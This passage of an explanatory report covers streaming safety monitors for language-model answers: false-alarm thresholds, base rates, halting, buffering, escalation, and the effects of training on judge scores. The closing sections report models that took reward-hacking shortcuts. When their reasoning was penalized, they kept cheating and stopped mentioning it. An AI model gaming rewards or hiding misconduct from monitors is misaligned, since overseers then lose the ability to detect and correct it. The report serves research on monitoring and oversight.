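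Waiting helps only if the monitor uses the new text. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes a monitor that had learned to judge the request instead of the answer. In its first training set, only 2.2% of unsafe answers contained any safe text before the harm, so the monitor could nearly always predict the label from the request alone. When tested on pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same request, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Training it further on such pairs, then averaging the old and new versions of the model, raised its average F1 over six tests from 72.8 to 83.6. The finished monitor stops the answer at once if a single token scores at least 0.975 for harm. Otherwise, it waits until two tokens in a row score at least 0.70.

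Holding text back makes waiting safer, because a sentence does no harm before the user sees it. In the formula, *h* falls to zero and the only downside is the delay. At 160 tokens per second, the speed in Yu and colleagues' calculation, holding back 30 tokens delays the start of an answer by about a fifth of a second. Those tokens would often show whether "Sure, here is how" leads to a refusal. If the harm begins several paragraphs later, a short buffer at the start gives no protection, so the monitor has to keep holding text back throughout the answer. A buffer as long as the answer would let the monitor judge finished text, but the user would lose the benefit of streaming.

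The earliest way to stop a harmful answer is to reject the request before the model writes anything. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected answers from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts. About half of the prompts were labelled "malicious", but only 3.66% of all the answers were harmful. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe, partly because the label often marked an attempt to override the model's instructions rather than a request for dangerous information. Still, rejecting all those prompts would have blocked mostly safe answers.

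Mishra and colleagues therefore propose letting the model begin its answer, which they say "trades rejection for exposure". On a measure that combines precision and recall, their five classifiers scored about 85% to 95% as high after 30% of an answer as they did on complete answers. The researchers did not run a monitor that stops answers, so the amount of harmful text users would see before a stop is unknown.

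### Setting a threshold by its error rate

Because *B* and *H* are hard to put numbers on, developers often fix an acceptable rate of false alarms instead. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, test a simple way to do this. A judge estimates after each step how likely the answer is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the estimate falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, they take *n* safe answers and find the highest value that satisfies

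(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here *k* is the number of those answers that would trigger an alarm at any step, and ε is the acceptable rate. With 999 safe answers and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 safe answers, none of them flagged. The limit then holds on average for new safe answers if they resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

Schirmer and colleagues tried this on mathematics solutions, with a process reward model as the judge. The simple threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. More elaborate statistical methods caught more of them, but much later. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of method. With false alarms at about 30%, the process reward model caught over 90% of a small model's wrong solutions, while a monitor based on the model's own token probabilities caught about half.

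### When harmful answers are rare

When harmful answers are rare, most of a monitor's stops can be mistakes even if it rarely stops a harmless answer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 answers, it stops 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its 1,094 stops are correct.

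Axelsson (1999) made this argument about programs that detect computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. A monitor using Mishra and colleagues' best classifier would have the same problem. In their test set, 3.56% of answers were harmful. The classifier caught 87.6% of these, and 74.9% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it flagged about 1.1% of safe answers. If only one answer in 1,000 were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, about 7.5% of its alarms would be correct.

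The share of a monitor's alerts that are right also depends on the kind of harmless material it sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied programs that detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alerts were right when 2% of runs contained attacks, and 0.4% when one in 1,000 did. At the 2% rate, the figure was 11.7% if the harmless runs were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all difficult cases. For a monitor of unfinished answers, the difficult harmless cases include answers that seem willing at first but end in a refusal.

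A monitor can be acceptable even if only 9% of its stops are correct. The first monitor makes 999 false stops for every 95 correct ones, or about 10.5 to one. If the harm prevented by a correct stop is more than 10.5 times as bad as a false stop, halting at every alarm is better than ignoring them all. That could easily be true of instructions for a chemical weapon but is rarely true of a rude joke. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that when attackers are rare, acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes policies that respond only after a period of waiting.

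### Choosing a response

Halting is the most expensive response to a false alarm. The alternatives differ in what the user loses if the answer was harmless, and in the risk that remains if it wasn't:

| Response | Cost if the answer was harmless | Remaining risk if it was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | The user sees more of it |
| Buffer | A delay | Harm may begin after the buffered text |
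| Escalate to a stronger check | Computing and perhaps a delay | The stronger check may make the same mistake |
| Restart | A delay and the loss of a good draft | The new draft may also be harmful |
| Halt | The rest of the answer | Only what the user has already seen |

The less a user loses from a response when the alarm is false, the lower the threshold for using that response can be. With the losses from the email example, halting is better than continuing if the chance of harm is above 20%. If the user loses only 0.1 from restarting, and restarting reliably produces a safe answer, the threshold for restarting is 0.1/(0.1 + 4), or about 2.4%.

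Escalation is especially useful when harm is rare, which is why Anthropic's two-stage system passes only suspicious exchanges to its larger classifier. Suppose a second check examines the 1,094 alarms in the example above, confirms 95% of the correct ones and rejects 95% of the false ones. About 90 correct stops and 50 false ones remain, so 64% of the stops are right, and the check that needs more compute runs on only about 1% of answers. A second check that is misled by the same opening would help much less. It may do better if it can see a few more sentences, but that requires either holding the text in a buffer or accepting that users may see some harmful content.

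Schirmer and colleagues also mention human review. People read too slowly to intervene before an answer that takes a few seconds to write is finished, but they can examine it afterwards. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists human review as one of three options. The other two are stopping the text and replacing the rest with a safe ending.

Restarting a mathematics answer makes sense if the expected outcome of a fresh attempt is better than that of the current prefix by enough to justify the extra writing. After 17 × 4 = 58, the chairs answer has a 70% chance of success, while a fresh attempt has about 95%. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time from scratch, a flawed beginning with a 10% chance of success is worth keeping. Restarting also achieves little if the model will make the same mistake again, as the household agents did when He and colleagues let them retry.

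### When judgements become training penalties

Using a judgement only to stop or select text does not change the model. If developers also use it as a reward or penalty in training, the model learns to write text that the judge scores highly, which may not be better.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes, for example, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call *reward hacking*, means earning a high grade without properly doing the task. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

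*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's full report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If shortcuts increased in proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a small improvement even though the total rose.

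This was one small run and not part of any production model. The rise in shortcuts may have had other causes, since training on an imperfect grade can encourage them by itself. The evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less is stronger, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning.

Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports a similar outcome in an earlier experiment at OpenAI. A monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of cases of one kind of cheating, and one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalized the reasoning of another model, it cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating.

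*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why unpenalized reasoning can be informative. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final output, and training changes the reasoning only in ways that help earn that reward. The reasoning may therefore contain things that the output is rewarded for hiding, such as an intention to misbehave. Penalizing the reasoning directly removes this advantage.

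There are still good reasons to reward intermediate text. A single score at the end of a solution thousands of tokens long does little to show which step earned it. Scoring each step gives the model more to learn from and can catch a right answer reached through bad reasoning. Harmful text that users see also needs its own penalty, however the answer ends.

A reward that penalizes admitting mistakes can teach a model to hide its corrections. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and any admission of a mistake loses 0.3. A model that has written 17 × 4 = 58 earns 0.7 if it openly corrects the product, but 1 if it silently switches to 68. If the penalty were more than 1 point, the model would score higher by leaving the wrong answer in place than by correcting it openly.

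Rewarding changes in the forecast avoids this particular problem. Each step's reward is the expected outcome after it minus the expected outcome before it, V_t − V_{t−1}. In the chairs answer, writing 58 lowers the forecast from 0.952 to 0.70, so its reward is −0.252. Writing 398 gets 0, the correction gets 0.28, and the right total gets 0.02. These rewards add up to 0.048, which is the final score of 1 minus the initial forecast of 0.952. The intermediate forecasts cancel in the sum, so an answer that recovers gets the same total reward as one that never went wrong.

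The intermediate values cancel even if the judge gets them wrong, as long as the last value is the true final score and training credits each step with all the rewards that follow. If training treats each step's reward separately, the judge's errors do matter, and the model can be rewarded for openings that only look promising. The method also doesn't help when the final score itself rewards shortcuts. Developers then need some way to see what the model is doing, and one of the few available may be to read reasoning that they haven't trained to look good.

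Selecting examples can also introduce penalties into training by accident. Sun and colleagues note that developers commonly use best-of-N to produce examples for later training. If a program drops answers with weak openings before they are finished, few of the resulting examples will start badly and recover. A model trained on them would get little practice at recovery, just as ordinary safety training gives models little practice at refusing late.
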